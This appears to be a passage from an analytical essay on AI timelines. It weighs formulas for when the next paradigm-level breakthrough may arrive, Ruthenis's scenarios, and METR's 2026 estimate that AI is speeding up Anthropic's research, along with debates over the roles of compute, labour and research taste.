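If an advance was made a years ago, the chance of an equally important one is 50% within the next a years and 25% within a/3 years. Alexander gives only the results, but they match this formula. The Transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as that within about five years. He points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI think it will take roughly that long.

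The formula also has a long tail, with a 25% chance that the next advance like the Transformer is more than 27 years away. It gives a 40% chance that the six years assumed for P in the example are enough.

Much depends on which past advance the missing one resembles. Alexander's list of landmarks contains several candidates:

| Landmark | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
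| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| Reasoning at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

So the formula doesn't settle the disagreement about how much is missing. It estimates the wait for any advance of a given size, but AGI may need a particular kind. If only half of such advances were the right kind, the chance of getting one within three years would fall from 25% to about 13%.

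Another assumption is that the pace of discovery stays roughly constant. Alexander answers the objection that the easy ideas are gone by saying that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which makes up for the loss. AI has gained researchers unusually fast and will soon have AIs doing research too, so he expects the next advance to come sooner than the formula predicts.

That reply is weaker if most of the new researchers work on language models. Alexander himself thinks laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. This is possible, but a few months is much shorter than a median of nine years. Which figure applies depends on whether the crucial idea already exists.

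### Breakthroughs without a memory

Ruthenis, whose four scenarios divide forecasters by what they think language models can do, took a different view of the timing in October 2025. Theoretical breakthroughs seemed memoryless to Ruthenis, meaning the chance of one in the coming year is the same however long people have already waited. If the average wait is m years, the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−t/m).

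This is consistent with Lindy's law if nobody knows m. Under Lindy's law, a long wait so far predicts a long wait ahead, and when m is unknown, a long wait is evidence that breakthroughs are rare. If a forecaster starts by treating every order of magnitude of m as equally likely, and then learns that the last breakthrough came a years ago, averaging over the possible values of m gives a probability of exactly a/(a + t) that no breakthrough comes in the next t years.

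If m is known, the forecast is close to Alexander's for the near future but differs for the distant future. A memoryless process with a median of nine years has a 25% chance of producing a breakthrough within 3.7 years, compared with three years under Alexander's formula. It has a 10% chance of taking more than 30 years, whereas Alexander's formula gives a 10% chance of taking more than 81.

Ruthenis admitted to going by feel rather than deriving a number. More than ten years seemed implausibly long to Ruthenis, because few pieces seemed to be missing. Adding one small trick to today's models might be enough, in which case somebody could already have found it. If the new paradigm needed major changes to the architecture and the training loop, scaling it up and optimising it would take at least five years.

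Alexander disagrees about that last step. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and that laboratories now have the hardware. He is probably right about the hardware. A new kind of learner would still need new code, new data and a lot of debugging, but today's agents can speed up this work more than any other part of the second stage.

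### Ruthenis's odds, a year later

Ruthenis also put probabilities on the four scenarios, but said the exact numbers were only illustrative. The last column of the table shows how those probabilities would change if the events of 2026 were four times as likely under each of the first three scenarios as under the fourth, though the factor of four is invented.

| Scenario | Is a new paradigm necessary? | October 2025 | After the illustrative update |
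|---|---|---|---|
| Already awake | No | 5% | 12.5% |
| Impending awakening | No | 10% | 25% |
| Sleepwalking singularity | Yes | 5% | 12.5% |
| Dead to the world | Yes | 80% | 50% |

The 80% also covered some tamer versions of the sleepwalking singularity, in which language models improve themselves but end up somewhere disappointing.

It seems right to give less weight to the "dead to the world" scenario, in which language models can't complete any task both autonomously and reliably, and people remain the bottleneck in research. The first claim looks wrong after a year in which models proved famous conjectures from a single prompt and ran multi-day training projects. The second is less clear, since people still choose the direction of the research. Faster progress alone doesn't refute the scenario, because Ruthenis allowed that even these limited models might greatly speed up research.

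Even after a large update, the chance that a new paradigm is necessary falls only from 85% to 62.5%. Evidence that language models can improve language models raises the probability of the sleepwalking singularity as well as that of the two scenarios that need no new paradigm. To tell these three scenarios apart, a forecaster would need evidence about where the improvement stops.

### How fast in-paradigm work is speeding up

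The best public evidence about s comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on it are rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

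METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that figure.

The estimate surprised some well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

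In the two-stage model, though, a speed-up of two is modest. If A counts years of work at the pace before October 2025, then s = 2, the first stage takes two years, and the two stages together take six. A naive extrapolation would raise s quickly, but the second stage would still take four years unless r rose too.

METR's other November result is about models' time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every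 version of the analysis, but plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Both results mostly cover work with checkable answers, where automated research should do best. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This suggests some progress in the kind of skill that r depends on, but the ratings are too coarse to yield a growth rate. Owen and Bye's test, in which agents achieved 15% of the gain from a published advance, doesn't yield one either.

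### Was it faster research or a different approach?

A capability index rises in the same way whether researchers tune the old recipe faster or switch to a better one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that METR may have measured a switch to a better recipe. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each sped up once, to about twice their earlier rate of improvement. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could therefore have come from adopting the same large-scale training on reasoning a year after OpenAI.

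If so, much of the acceleration comes from a new training objective that people introduced, and it is weak evidence about automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise links the industry's earlier acceleration to reasoning models. METR's staff saw internal data that nostalgebraist didn't. METR agrees that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, but claims that AI is the main reason progress is still fast now. The public index can't settle this, because a new approach can also keep progress fast for a year or more while a laboratory scales it up.

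Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress leaves the same question open. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also published Anthropic's pretraining loss since Claude 1, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text before any reward training. As Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on the reward stage, so the curve can't show gains from training on reasoning.

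"Algorithmic progress" usually means everything that lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute, from cleaner data to a new architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to separate some of these sources by training small models with every combination of the public recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the measured gain therefore came from ordinary work within the existing paradigm.

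But those runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. At about 10¹⁵ operations, switching to the Transformer helped as much as using 6 times the compute, and at 10¹⁷ it helped as much as using 28 times the compute. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives a factor of 91. One change of architecture therefore keeps adding to measured algorithmic progress for years as training runs grow, even if researchers invent nothing else.

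This could make s look larger than it is, because part of the measured progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees in principle but expects the effect to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months and the scale of training changes little in that time. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the usual statistical assumptions can change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

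### Compute and research taste

Faster researchers don't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments also take computing power. A formula of Greenblatt's, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this precise:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If C stays fixed, doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour, which is also METR's guess in a note from July 2026. A tenfold speed-up, as in the two-stage example, would take about 66 times the labour. If C grows too, doubling both L and C is enough to double progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that expansion separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

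In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers a larger speed-up in labour from METR's estimate. If overall capabilities grow twice as fast without extra growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. She gives labour and compute equal weight, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might raise the speed-up to ten times. Anthropic's staff report about twelve times. Self-reports are weak evidence, but her estimate relies mainly on METR's.

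These figures bear on an argument Ruthenis made in early 2025, that AI short of general intelligence might double the productivity of research labour but couldn't multiply it by ten. Ruthenis argued that laboratories already kept all their chips busy, that AI engineers would use some of the same compute, and that tricks that work on small models often fail on large ones. Most importantly, progress depended on research taste, the ability to pick the right idea out of many and commit a large training run to it. Better engineers could help senior researchers with that only by returning results sooner or bringing them better ideas.

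Another participant replied that most of the labour was engineering, and that laboratories valued fast engineers about as much as people with good taste. Engineers can also make experiments use less compute, which eases the limit on compute. Fifty AI engineers, each active a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year, comparable to human salaries. The participant gave a 20% chance that, by January 2027, AI would make OpenAI's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. If Cotra is right about Anthropic, the reply has proved more accurate than the objection, at least for tasks with clear answers.

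The objection is stronger against r. Small tests are least reliable for radical ideas, so a search for paradigms probably relies more on large experiments. Suppose labour has a weight of only 0.2 in that search, instead of 0.55. A tenfold gain in labour would then speed up in-paradigm work 3.5 times and the search for a paradigm 1.6 times. The 0.2 is a guess, but with a weight that low, compute alone could hold r near the value in the example.

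Taste could do the same. If AI makes engineering ten times as fast and does nothing for the rest of the search, r = 1.5 means that the rest makes up 63% of the work. That part would consist of choosing among ideas, thinking about failures and deciding what to scale up. AI could shorten it without excellent taste, by ruling out bad ideas early. If AI halved the time this part takes, r would rise to 2.8, and the second stage would shrink from four years to about two.
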